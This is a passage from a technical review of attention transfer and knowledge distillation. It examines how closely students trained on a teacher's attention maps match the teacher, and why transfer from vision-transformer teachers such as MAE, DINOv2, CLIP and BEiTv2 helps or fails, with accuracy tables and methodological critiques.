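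Attention was no longer the best method with a second teacher, the larger multilingual model mBART. mBART attended mostly to the last source token, whichever word it was producing. For German, with human translations as the target, multiplying by the attention map gave a BLEU of 39.0, compared with 51.4 for Value Zeroing and 26.1 without a map. A large weight on the last token is poor evidence of which words the teacher used, and a method that also measures the effect of the value vectors partly corrects for this.

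### How closely distilled students match their teachers

Work on knowledge distillation, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities, gives some idea of how much agreement to expect. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguished a student's fidelity to its teacher from its performance on unseen data, and found that students often predicted very differently from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. In one of its experiments, adding synthetic pictures to an image dataset raised fidelity but lowered accuracy on the test set.

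In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) partly revised that finding. They varied the amount of training data and found that the students that gained most from distillation also agreed more with their teachers. The gains were largest when data was scarce, as with Pruthi and colleagues' explanations. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, distillation added 25 points of accuracy with about a tenth of the data and only 2 points with all of it. Agreement still levelled off below 100%, even when students had up to 20 times as much data as the teacher had learned from. Lanzillotta and colleagues advise caution about this last result because they had not tuned the training settings.

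High agreement can also arise without any teaching. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared distilled students with a control network that had the same architecture and starting values as the teacher but learned from the correct labels, in a different order. On the image dataset TinyImageNet, the teacher was right on 60.5% of pictures and the control disagreed with it on 15.3%, so they must have made the same mistake on at least 24% of all pictures, more than half of the teacher's mistakes. A distilled student disagreed with the teacher on 15.1%, so distillation had added almost nothing to the agreement.

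Distillation had more effect when the teacher was trained on randomly altered pictures. The control disagreed with this teacher on 19.6% of pictures, while the distilled student disagreed on 13.6%. Distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher by about 12 points on pictures the teacher got wrong, far more than on pictures the teacher got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on errors disproportionately. Part of the imbalance may instead arise because two competent networks already agree on most of the pictures the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

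In the same experiment, accuracy rose while agreement with the teacher fell. As another control, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, so the student learned nothing from the teacher. One of these students had the highest accuracy, 65.7%, compared with about 64% for the distilled students. But it disagreed with the teacher on 24.0% of pictures. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it as the best student.

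In attention transfer, therefore, a high agreement score or shared mistakes are not enough without a control student that lacks the teacher's attention. Pruthi and colleagues use a student that learns from the teacher's answers without explanations as this control. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment could have had one too by measuring how often students with uniform or self-learned weights gave the same answers as the LSTM.

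Language models show the same gap between performance and agreement. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning tasks. With a 14-billion-parameter teacher, small students gave the same final answer as the teacher on up to 89.1% of problems in AddSub and 94.5% in MultiArith, both arithmetic tests. Students that agreed more with the teacher were not generally more accurate, and on MultiArith the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was −0.63.

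Ramesh and colleagues also used BLEU to measure how closely the students' written reasoning matched the teacher's. Distillation increased the overlap, but the overlap had almost no correlation with accuracy on AddSub or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Overlap in wording is a crude measure, since two texts can describe the same steps in different words, but they got nearly the same ranking when they compared the texts' meaning using sentence vectors.

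Agreement on the final answer also ignores how confident the two models are. If the teacher gives a review a 0.51 probability of being positive and the student gives it 0.99, the two count as agreeing, although their total variation distance is 0.48. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the full probability distributions as well as the decisions. For models that write text, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares complete responses.

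Agreement on an ordinary test set can also hide differences on other inputs. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites tests of distilled code models on programs that had been rewritten without changing their behaviour. The tests found discrepancies of up to 62% between students and teachers that accuracy had not revealed.

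## Copying attention between vision transformers

Li and colleagues used attention transfer to study what a vision transformer learns in pre-training. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors with transformer layers. Developers usually pre-train such a network on a general task, then fine-tune it by continuing to train all its parameters on the task they care about. In the main experiments, the pre-training task was masked autoencoding (MAE), in which the network receives only some of the patches and must reconstruct the rest. The final task was to classify the photographs of ImageNet-1K into 1,000 classes.

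Pre-training is usually thought to help because the network learns useful features, meaning hidden states that describe the picture well. Li and colleagues proposed that the network mainly learns which patches should exchange information. Attention transfer can distinguish between these explanations because the student receives only the attention maps and has to learn its features from scratch, whereas fine-tuning passes on features and attention together.

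The student is as large as the teacher. In most experiments both were ViT-L, a network with 24 layers of 16 heads. Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word student, a ViT-L student mixes information between patches in every layer. If the student does well, the teacher's attention maps are useful for routing information, but a large weight on a patch doesn't necessarily mean that the patch itself is informative. The experiment also doesn't test whether a simpler model could perform the teacher's task.

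### The two procedures

Attention copy works as follows.

1. Run a picture through the pre-trained teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, and keep the attention map of every head.
2. Run the same picture through the student, which starts from random values, and use the teacher's map in each head in place of the student's own.
3. Compare the student's predicted class with the correct label and adjust the student's parameters.
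4. At test time, run each new picture through both networks, since the student still needs the teacher's maps.

Running two networks is expensive, so Li and colleagues treat attention copy mainly as a scientific probe.

Attention distillation, in which the student computes its own maps, needs the teacher only in training. The loss term that pulls these maps towards the teacher's is a cross-entropy, and the published code, *attention transfer*, uses the teacher's map as the target. For one picture, the total loss is

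$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{18} \frac{1}{HN} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( -\sum_{j=1}^{N} A^{T}_{\ell h i j} \,\ln A^{S}_{\ell h i j} \Big)$$

Here $A^T$ and $A^S$ are the teacher's and student's attention maps, $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ is the head. There are $H = 16$ heads and $N = 197$ tokens, made up of 196 patches and a classification token. The main experiment used $\lambda = 3$ and matched attention only in the first 18 layers, so the student learned its own attention in the last six.

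Suppose one row of the teacher's map gives four patches the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the student's weights are uniform, the cross-entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If they match the teacher's, it is 0.94, which is the entropy of the teacher's row and the lowest possible value. The difference of 0.45 is the KL divergence from the teacher's weights to the student's uniform weights. Since the teacher's entropy does not depend on the student's weights, minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising this divergence.

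Unlike ordinary knowledge distillation, this procedure doesn't require the teacher to have been trained on the student's task. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) later used attention maps from a pre-trained vision transformer to guide the training of diffusion transformers, which generate images.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

| ViT-L model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 83.0 |
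| Attention copy from the pre-trained teacher | 85.1 |
| Attention copy from the fine-tuned model | 85.6 |
| Attention distillation from the pre-trained teacher | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning improves on training from scratch by 2.7 points, and attention copy recovers most of that gap:

$$\frac{85.1 - 83.0}{85.7 - 83.0} = \frac{2.1}{2.7} = 77.8\%$$

The copied maps came from a teacher trained to reconstruct patches, without class labels. Copying from the fine-tuned model instead closed nearly all the remaining gap, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that adapting the attention to the task helps but is not crucial. However, the fine-tuned model had been trained to classify, so its maps of the test pictures may also have contained information about its answers. Distillation avoids this problem because the student processes the test pictures without the teacher.

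Whether distillation exactly matches fine-tuning depends on the settings. Distillation reached 85.3% with $\lambda = 1$ and 84.7% with $\lambda = 0.3$. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation outperforms copying because the student can depart from the teacher's maps when the task requires it. But the distilled student also trained for 200 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the copying student, which may explain some of the difference.

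Each setting has a single score without error bars. With 50,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so the choice of pictures cannot explain the 2.1-point gain from copying. Differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points between settings are much less certain. Repeating the runs would take a lot of computing time, since 100 passes with attention transfer take about 2,700 GPU-hours.

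Li and colleagues also trained a student to match the pre-trained teacher's features instead of its attention, and it reached only 81.3% accuracy. It is unclear whether matching features helped, because the paper gives two figures for training from scratch: 79.7% in the table with this result and 83.0% elsewhere. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the comparison with a smaller MAE teacher and 20 passes through the data. Matching features raised accuracy by 2.2 points over training from scratch, and matching attention raised it by 8.1.

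This comparison is somewhat unfair to features. Feature distillation trains the student to match the teacher's original pre-trained features, but features that suit reconstruction are not ideal for classification, and fine-tuning changes them considerably in the later layers. A better comparison gives students the same attention and varies only their initial parameters. With the MAE teacher's attention, a student that started from random parameters reached 85.1% and one that started from MAE's parameters reached 85.4%, so pre-trained features added only 0.3 points. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary because they did not tune the training settings for pre-trained students.

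### Untrained teachers and averaged maps

As a control, Li and colleagues transferred attention from a ViT-L with random parameters. The student reached 72.7% accuracy with copying and 76.3% with distillation, compared with 83.0% with no transfer. The benefit of attention transfer therefore depends on what the teacher has learned.

An untrained vision transformer attends almost equally to every patch, so this control is similar to the uniform baseline for text classifiers. Copying attention from the pre-trained teacher gave a score 12.4 points higher than copying from the untrained one, but most of that difference comes from the harm done by near-uniform attention. A student that learned its own attention scored 10.3 points higher than one with the untrained teacher's maps. Using the pre-trained maps added another 2.1 points, which is the fairer measure of their contribution.

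The control also doesn't show which properties of the maps matter. To find out, Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's maps in various ways before copying them.

| Teacher's maps averaged over | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 |
| Layers | 82.7 |
| Heads | 82.2 |
| Attending positions | 79.9 |
| Pictures | 79.7 |

Averaging the maps over pictures gave each head a single map that it used for every input. The student still did 7 points better with these fixed maps than with the untrained teacher, perhaps because a fixed map can encode general rules such as attending to neighbouring patches. But it did 5.4 points worse than with the original maps, so a large part of their benefit comes from how they vary between pictures.

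Averaging over the attending positions leaves one row of weights per head, which shows how much attention each patch receives overall, similar to what heat maps of vision transformers often show. The student reached only 79.9% with the averaged weights, less than it could reach without a teacher. A heat map of the most attended patches therefore omits which patches attend to which others, which is much of what makes the attention maps useful.

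### Layers, heads and queries

Li and colleagues also copied only some of the layers and let the student learn its own attention in the rest. Accuracy rose with the number of copied layers, and copying the last layers helped more than copying the first. Copying the last 15 of the 24 layers worked almost as well as copying all of them. Li and colleagues infer that a vision transformer can learn simple features by itself if it has guidance on how to combine them into more complex ones.

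The later maps may also help more because they can contain results from the teacher's earlier layers. For example, if those layers have separated a bird from the branch it sits on, a later map can pass this result to the student.

The pattern was slightly different for distillation. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy was 85.3% with the first 18 layers, 85.5% with the first 21 and 85.1% with all 24. The attention maps from the last few layers may suit reconstruction better than classification, although the differences in accuracy are small.

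Copying 12 of the 16 heads in each layer worked nearly as well as copying all of them. Li and colleagues took the first 12, so the result does not show which heads matter.

They also copied queries and keys separately. Copying both is equivalent to copying the attention map, but a student that receives only the teacher's queries learns its own keys and can change where it attends. This student reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for copying complete maps and 84.4% for copying only the keys. Its maps resembled the teacher's less than those of the student given the keys, so closer imitation of the maps did not always mean higher accuracy. A student trained by distilling the queries reached only 81.3%, perhaps because it had to learn suitable keys while its queries were still changing.

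Copying only the values also gave 84.4%, which recovers just over half the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning. Here the student learns where to attend, and the teacher supplies the content that attention moves. The experiments therefore support the claim that a student can do without the teacher's features, but they don't show that those features are useless.

### Whether the student became the teacher

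The student might do well simply by rebuilding the teacher's features from its maps, which contain a great deal of information. For each picture, a ViT-L computes $24 \times 16 \times 197 \times 197$ attention weights, or about 15 million, whereas the picture has about 150,000 pixel values. Because queries and keys have only 64 components per head, about 9.7 million numbers are enough to determine the weights, but that is still far more than the number of pixel values.

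To test this, Li and colleagues compared the students' hidden states with those of the fine-tuned model, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measures whether inputs that have similar hidden states in one network also have similar ones in the other. In its simplest form, for matrices $X$ and $Y$ that hold one centred hidden state per row, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

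where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if one network's hidden states are rotated or uniformly rescaled. This matters because two networks can store the same information along different directions.

As measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), the students that copied or distilled attention were about as dissimilar to the fine-tuned model as a network trained from scratch. The pre-trained and fine-tuned models were very similar in the early layers, so the students probably did not reproduce the pre-trained teacher's early features either. CKA can miss similarities that involve more complicated transformations, so it cannot rule out every kind of feature copying.

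Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured how closely students' attention matches the teacher's, using a smaller vision transformer and 100 ImageNet classes. The average KL divergence from the teacher's maps was 0.017 for distilled students and 1.65 for fine-tuned models, even though the fine-tuned models started with the teacher's parameters. Fine-tuning and distillation can reach similar accuracy with quite different attention.

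The distilled student and the fine-tuned model also made different predictions. Each was right on 85.7% of pictures, but when Li and colleagues averaged the two models' class probabilities, accuracy rose to 86.3%. If both models choose the same wrong class for a picture, the average chooses it too, so the improvement must have come from pictures on which they disagreed.

The ensemble's gain in accuracy proves that the models disagree on at least 0.6% of pictures, but two models that are each 85.7% accurate could disagree on as many as 28.6%. Averaging also tends to improve accuracy for two independently trained networks, so counting how often the models chose the same class would be more informative than measuring the ensemble's accuracy.

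To test whether attention explains a model's predictions, the most useful comparison would be between the fine-tuned model and the student that copied its attention maps. The two have identical attention on every picture, so wherever they chose different classes, the maps alone could not explain either choice. Li and colleagues report this student's accuracy, 85.6%, but not how often it agrees with the fine-tuned model. The pre-trained MAE teacher cannot be used for this comparison because it reconstructs patches and does not predict classes.

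### Other teachers and datasets

The results also depend on the teacher and its size. ViT-L is larger than ViT-B and smaller than ViT-H. MoCo-v3 and DINO are pre-training methods that use unlabeled images, while FLIP learns from images paired with text.

| Teacher | Scratch | Copy | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 82.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
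| MAE, ViT-H | 83.0 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-L | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 82.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| FLIP, ViT-L | 83.0 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that attention copy keeps most of the benefit of every pre-training method. Their figures support this for FLIP and the two larger MAE models. With the other three teachers, copying did slightly worse than training from scratch. Distillation beat training from scratch with all six teachers, though by only 0.3 points with MoCo-v3 and DINO. Qin and colleagues later found other teachers for which both procedures do harm.

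Transfer was also weaker when the teacher had learned from different pictures. Li and colleagues pre-trained an MAE teacher on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and used it for ImageNet classification. Fine-tuning reached 85.2%, but attention copy reached only 83.1%, almost the same as training from scratch. FLIP was an exception, because its attention transferred well even though the model was trained on a different collection of two billion pictures. A very large and varied collection may produce attention that suits many datasets.

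They found a similar weakness with an ImageNet teacher and the iNaturalist datasets, where the task is to identify animal and plant species.

| Dataset | Scratch | Copy | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 75.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 79.9 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 83.8 |

On the 2017 data, distillation scored 6.6 points below fine-tuning and 19.6 points above training from scratch, a much larger gain than on ImageNet. It recovered 75% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning on the 2017 data, 63% on the 2018 data and 78% on the 2019 data. Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of $\lambda$. Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ outside the main experiment, and with that setting distillation recovered only 85% of the gap on ImageNet itself.

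Object detection gave a similar result even though pre-training and the final task used the same pictures. At locating objects in COCO pictures, a ViT-B scored 39.1 when trained from scratch, 43.6 with attention distilled from a model pre-trained on COCO, and 46.3 when the pre-trained model was fine-tuned. Distillation recovered about 63% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning.

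Finally, Li and colleagues tested the ImageNet models on unusual pictures without further training. ImageNet-A contains photographs hard for standard classifiers, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected the same way as the original test set.

| Test set | Scratch | Copy | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
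| ImageNet-A | 32.0 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

The distilled and fine-tuned models had the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the distilled model was 2.2 to 2.8 points worse on the three test sets that differ most from ImageNet, and only 0.5 points worse on ImageNet-V2. Li and colleagues infer that pre-trained features help with unfamiliar pictures even when a student doesn't need them for familiar ones. However, Ponnock found that longer training closed most of a similar gap in smaller models.

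## When copied attention fails or loses robustness

Li and colleagues tested their two procedures with only a few kinds of teacher. Qin and colleagues ran both procedures with 20 pre-trained vision transformers from 11 families (a family is one design and training recipe in up to three sizes). Each student was a standard vision transformer of the teacher's size and learned to classify ImageNet-1K in 20 passes through the data. A transfer counted as a failure if the student scored below an identical model trained without a teacher.

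Seven families helped the student: DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM. Four hurt it: DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens, CLIP and BEiTv2. The split was the same for copying and distillation and for every model size tested. The largest gain was 13.9 points, from copying the smallest DeiT, and the largest loss was 5.1 points, from copying the larger DINOv2 with registers. For the six teachers of size Small, the table shows the change in accuracy from the 63.1% that a student reached without a teacher.

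| Teacher | Copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | +12.2 | +12.4 |
| iBOT | +11.9 | +12.1 |
| DINO | +11.1 | +12.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| DINOv2 with registers | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| DINOv2 | −3.2 | −1.5 |

The standard deviation over three random seeds was below 0.2 points for each entry, so even the loss of 0.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The sizes of the gains are harder to interpret because a student is still far from fully trained after 20 passes. Distilling from a ViT-B pre-trained with MAE added 8.1 points here but only 0.9 in Li and colleagues' much longer training, so much of the gain here comes from faster learning.

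Qin and colleagues overlook FLIP when they state that all the teachers in the earlier work belong to the successful families. FLIP, which is not in their benchmark, learns from images paired with text, as CLIP does, yet its attention transferred well. Comparing the two directly could help show what makes CLIP fail.

### Longer training, other data and separate components

The failures don't seem to come from slow learning, because they persisted with longer training. Qin and colleagues extended distillation to 100 passes for the Small versions of DeiT, DINO and the two kinds of DINOv2. DeiT and DINO still helped their students, while both kinds of DINOv2 still hurt theirs. On ImageNet-A, the student without a teacher scored 9.2% after 100 passes, compared with 17.6% with DeiT's attention and 6.0% with DINOv2's.

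The split between teachers also appeared on iNaturalist. On the 2017 version, accuracy was 26.6% without a teacher, 44.7% with DeiT as the teacher and 24.4% with DINOv2. The 2018 and 2019 versions gave the same pattern.

To locate the problem, the researchers copied a teacher's weights into either the student's attention layers or its feed-forward networks, then trained the whole student.

| Weights loaded from the teacher | DeiT-S | DINOv2-S | CLIP-B |
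|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 65.3 | 70.3 |
| Attention | 71.7 | 63.7 | 69.4 |
| Feed-forward | 77.7 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| Both | 79.3 | 71.0 | 80.1 |

Feed-forward weights copied alone helped with all three teachers, while attention weights copied alone helped only with DeiT. DINOv2's and CLIP's attention weights lowered accuracy by themselves, but adding them to the teacher's feed-forward weights raised it by 1.8 points with DINOv2 and 5.4 with CLIP. These attention weights seem to work only with hidden states similar to the ones they were trained on, although Qin and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the attention.

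The researchers could not trace the harm to a particular layer or component. Transferring any number of DINOv2's layers, counted from the top or the bottom, left the student below its baseline. The student lost 5.2 points when it copied only the queries, 5.7 with only the keys and 15.9 with only the values, compared with 3.2 when it copied the full attention. With DeiT, the student gained about 15 points from copying any one of the three.

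### Adding the missing parts

The four failing teachers have parts that the standard student lacks. Both DINOv2 teachers have LayerScale, which multiplies each component of a layer's output by a learned factor before adding it to the hidden state. CLIP has an extra normalisation step before the first layer. BEiTv2 has LayerScale and a relative position bias, which is a learned number that raises or lowers an attention score depending on how far apart two patches are.

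Qin and colleagues added these parts to the student with random starting values and repeated the transfer. This time, the transfer helped with all four families. The accuracies below are calculated from their baselines and reported changes.

| Teacher | Student | No transfer | Copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | standard | 63.1 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| DINOv2-S | with LayerScale | 60.1 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
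| BEiTv2-B | standard | 69.0 | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| BEiTv2-B | with both parts | 66.3 | 84.2 | 76.5 |

The added parts lower accuracy when there is no teacher, so they do not improve the student in general. With LayerScale and copied attention, the DINOv2 student scored 10.7 points more than the standard student trained alone, which is the higher baseline. For BEiTv2, copying attention without the added parts lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. LayerScale alone reduced that drop to 2.1 points and the position bias alone reduced it to 1.3, but only the two together produced a gain.

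In the BEiTv2 experiment, the student reached a surprisingly high 84.2% after 20 passes from random parameters, slightly more than the 83.6% that Li and colleagues got by fine-tuning a ViT-B pre-trained with MAE. The two figures are not directly comparable because the teachers differ, but the effect is large enough to justify an independent replication.

Another comparison suggests that LayerScale mainly affects attention distillation. With the larger DINOv2-B as teacher, LayerScale turned a loss of 2.3 points from attention distillation into a gain of 9.5. The gain from matching the teacher's features also rose, from 1.7 to 5.1 points, but each gain is measured against a baseline student of the same design. If LayerScale lowers that baseline by about 3 points, as it did for the Small student, the lower baseline could explain nearly all of the increase for features.

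It is less clear why LayerScale matters so much, because a standard student can already represent what it does. If $z$ is the weighted sum of values, $W_O$ the output matrix and $\gamma$ the vector of learned factors, then

$$\gamma \odot (W_O z) = \big(\text{diag}(\gamma)\, W_O\big)\, z$$

The student could therefore learn an output matrix with the factors already multiplied in, and do the same for the last matrix in each feed-forward network. For DINOv2, "architectural mismatch" must then mean that the student can compute a suitable function but has trouble learning one.

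The gains from the repair are relative to training without a teacher, so they also do not show that attention carries everything useful in these teachers. Showing that attention recovers the full benefit of pre-training would require a comparison with fine-tuning.

### Explanations that the researchers rejected

Qin and colleagues tested whether an unsuitable loss function had caused the failures. They replaced cross-entropy with mean squared error, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the sum of absolute differences, and varied the weight of each. A larger weight always did more harm with the two DINOv2 teachers, although it always helped with DeiT and DINO.

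They also looked for a property of pre-training that the failing teachers share, and found a counterexample to each candidate:

- DINOv2 learns by self-distillation (predicting the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself), but so does DINO, which transfers well.
- CLIP learns by matching images to text, but so does SigLIP2.
- BEiTv2 learns to fill in hidden patches, but so do MAE and iBOT.
- DINOv2 did not learn from ImageNet, but neither did SAM.
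- DINOv2 directs much of its attention to a few tokens, known as attention sinks, but so does DeiT.
- The researchers had to convert DINOv2 from patches 14 pixels wide to 16, but CLIP needed no conversion and also failed.

The quality of the heat maps did not predict success either. The researchers used the attention from the classification token to draw boxes around objects in 2,000 pictures and scored how well the boxes fitted. In the last layer, the score was 79.9% for DINO-B, 69.8% for DINOv2-B, 68.9% for CLIP-B and 51.6% for DeiT-B, even though DeiT's maps were among the most useful to a student.

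Each counterexample shows that one property alone is not enough to cause failure. A combination of properties still could, and the four families may fail for different reasons. The repair is better evidence because it changes the student while keeping the teacher fixed. Qin and colleagues propose a stricter test but leave it to future work. They would pre-train two teachers with the same data and objective, one with the extra parts and one without, then transfer attention from each to a standard student.

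### What the student actually received

In Li and colleagues' attention copy, the teacher processes each picture and the student uses the resulting maps. Qin and colleagues define attention copy differently, as copying the teacher's attention projection weights (its query, key and value matrices) and keeping them frozen. If $X_T$ and $X_S$ hold the hidden states of the teacher and student, the two procedures give these maps (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$):

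$$A_{\text{maps}} = \text{softmax}\big(X_T W_Q W_K^\top X_T^\top\big), \qquad A_{\text{weights}} = \text{softmax}\big(X_S W_Q W_K^\top X_S^\top\big)$$

The student's attention weights match the teacher's only if the student's hidden states suit the teacher's matrices. Suppose the teacher represents two patches as (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a score is the product of their first components. The first patch has a score of 4 with itself and 0 with the other, which gives attention weights of 0.98 and 0.02. If a student stored the same information with the components swapped, both of the first patch's scores would be 0 and its weights would be 0.5 each.

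Other passages in the paper, such as Qin and colleagues' statement that the repaired student did better "with the same teacher maps", suggest that the student received the maps themselves. But the BEiTv2 results are hard to reconcile with this. A relative position bias enters the scores before the softmax, so it cannot affect a student that receives finished maps for every layer. Yet adding the bias to a student that already had LayerScale changed the effect of copying from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 17.9. This would make sense if the student computed its own scores with frozen weights, or if the copied maps lacked the teacher's bias.

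The difference matters because the student may never have had the teacher's maps, so a failure with frozen weights would not show that those maps are useless to a standard student.

The paper's explanation of the failures has a similar problem, because in distillation at least part of the failure is that the student did not match the teacher's attention. Qin and colleagues write that the key issue is whether matched attention patterns still work in the student, rather than whether the student can match them. But their measurements after distillation showed that the standard student had failed to reproduce the teacher's attention in the last three of its 12 layers. For DINOv2, CLIP and BEiTv2, the KL divergence was near zero in the earlier layers and rose sharply at the end. In students with the added parts, it stayed low throughout.

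Several attempts to fix the last three layers without changing the student's design help separate the two possibilities. The table shows the change in accuracy with DINOv2-S as teacher, relative to the same student design trained without a teacher.

| Transfer | Copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| First nine layers only | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| First nine, with the ninth layer's map reused in the last three | +0.8 | −5.4 |
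| All layers, last three weighted ten times as heavily | not applicable | −8.6 |
| All layers, with LayerScale added | +13.7 | +10.2 |

The second row is the best evidence for Qin and colleagues' explanation. The standard student can match the teacher's attention almost perfectly in the first nine layers, but distilling only those layers still lowered accuracy, even though the student was free to learn its own attention in the rest. So copying attention can apparently reduce accuracy even when the student matches it well. The poor match in the last layers may result from hidden states that have already developed differently from the teacher's.

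Late layers also cause problems when students imitate features. In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found that aligning a student's late-layer features with those of a larger vision transformer made the student worse. They attribute this to the student having too few channels to reproduce the teacher's encoding. That explanation cannot apply here, because the student and teacher are the same size.

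### A close match with delayed robustness

Ponnock avoided these problems by using the same design, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, for the teacher and the students, and measured directly how closely the students' attention matched the teacher's. The teacher learned by masked autoencoding on 100 ImageNet classes. The students then learned to classify images from those classes, with three random seeds for each method.

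The distilled students' attention was very close to the teacher's, with an average KL divergence of 0.017. For comparison, changing weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 gives a divergence of 0.018. The fine-tuned models averaged 1.65, and models trained from scratch averaged 2.15. No layer of any distilled student exceeded 0.042, so divergence did not rise sharply in the last layers the way it did in Qin and colleagues' standard students.

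The distilled students lost a larger share of their accuracy on unusual pictures than the fine-tuned models did. Ponnock divided accuracy on each of four shifted test sets by accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes, and called the average ratio effective robustness. For the first seed, it was 0.494 for the fine-tuned model and 0.437 for the distilled student. The gap of 0.057 was larger than 0.01, the smallest gap that Ponnock had decided would count before training any model.

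The attention matched so closely that a poor copy could not be the cause. Training time was a more plausible cause. Each run stopped once accuracy on ordinary pictures had not improved for 25 passes, which happened at very different times for the three distilled students. Ponnock reran all three for the full 300 passes.

| Seed | Original stop (passes) | Robustness gap at the stop | Gap after 300 passes |
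|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 220 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 290 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

Two of the three gaps fell below the threshold, and the third ended just above it. During the extra passes, the first student gained 6 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures, and its robustness ratio rose from 0.437 to 0.490. Its attention barely changed by comparison. Ponnock tracked redundancy, a measure of how similarly different patches distribute their attention, and found that it had settled near the teacher's value by pass 24. The student's attention was therefore a poor indicator of its accuracy or robustness.

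A more accurate model may also have a better ratio, so Ponnock compared saved versions of the fine-tuned and distilled models that had about the same accuracy. At around 88%, the highest accuracy both reached, the gaps between their ratios were 0.004, −0.003 and 0.005. At lower accuracies the gaps were larger, some positive and some negative.

In the last test, Ponnock deliberately changed the attention by adding a penalty on redundancy to the distillation loss, at four strengths. The strongest penalty lowered redundancy from 0.468 to 0.444, about half the difference between the distilled and fine-tuned models. Average robustness at equal accuracy changed by less than one percentage point at every strength.

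This result is weaker than it looks. The 95% intervals for the averages extended 2.6 to 7.7 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The fine-tuned models had a redundancy of 0.513, which means the penalty moved the students away from the more robust models' attention. The test also covered only one property of attention, over a narrow range. Even with the strongest penalty, the average divergence from the teacher was only 0.0135, so the attention changed very little overall.

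Ponnock concludes that the missing robustness probably lies in the features, which the student has to learn for itself and take longer to develop. This agrees with Li and colleagues' suggestion about their own robustness gap, but Ponnock reaches the conclusion by elimination. Comparing the students' hidden states before and after the extra passes would test it more directly.

The size and even the direction of the early gap also depend on how robustness is defined. A common alternative to the ratio measures how much a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. When Ponnock recalculated the early gaps this way, with all 24 models as the reference group, the distilled student was more robust than the fine-tuned model for two of the three seeds. Robustness also appeared to fall with longer training instead of rising. The comparisons at equal accuracy avoid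 most of this disagreement, because both definitions then rank the models in the same order.

The fully trained distilled students still trailed the fine-tuned models on ImageNet-A with every seed, but were ahead on ImageNet-R. On pictures with artificial damage such as added noise, the ratio was about 0.71 for these students and 0.755 for the one fine-tuned model tested. It is not yet known whether longer training would also close the gap in Li and colleagues' much larger models. Ponnock suggests testing this by extending their 200-pass schedule.

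### An order for the checks

These studies suggest first checking how closely the student's attention matches the teacher's, since this needs no further training. The experimenter runs both models on unseen inputs and compares their attention layer by layer, because an average over 12 layers could hide three bad ones. With attention copy, the maps should be identical, so any difference would mean the student had received something else, such as frozen weights.

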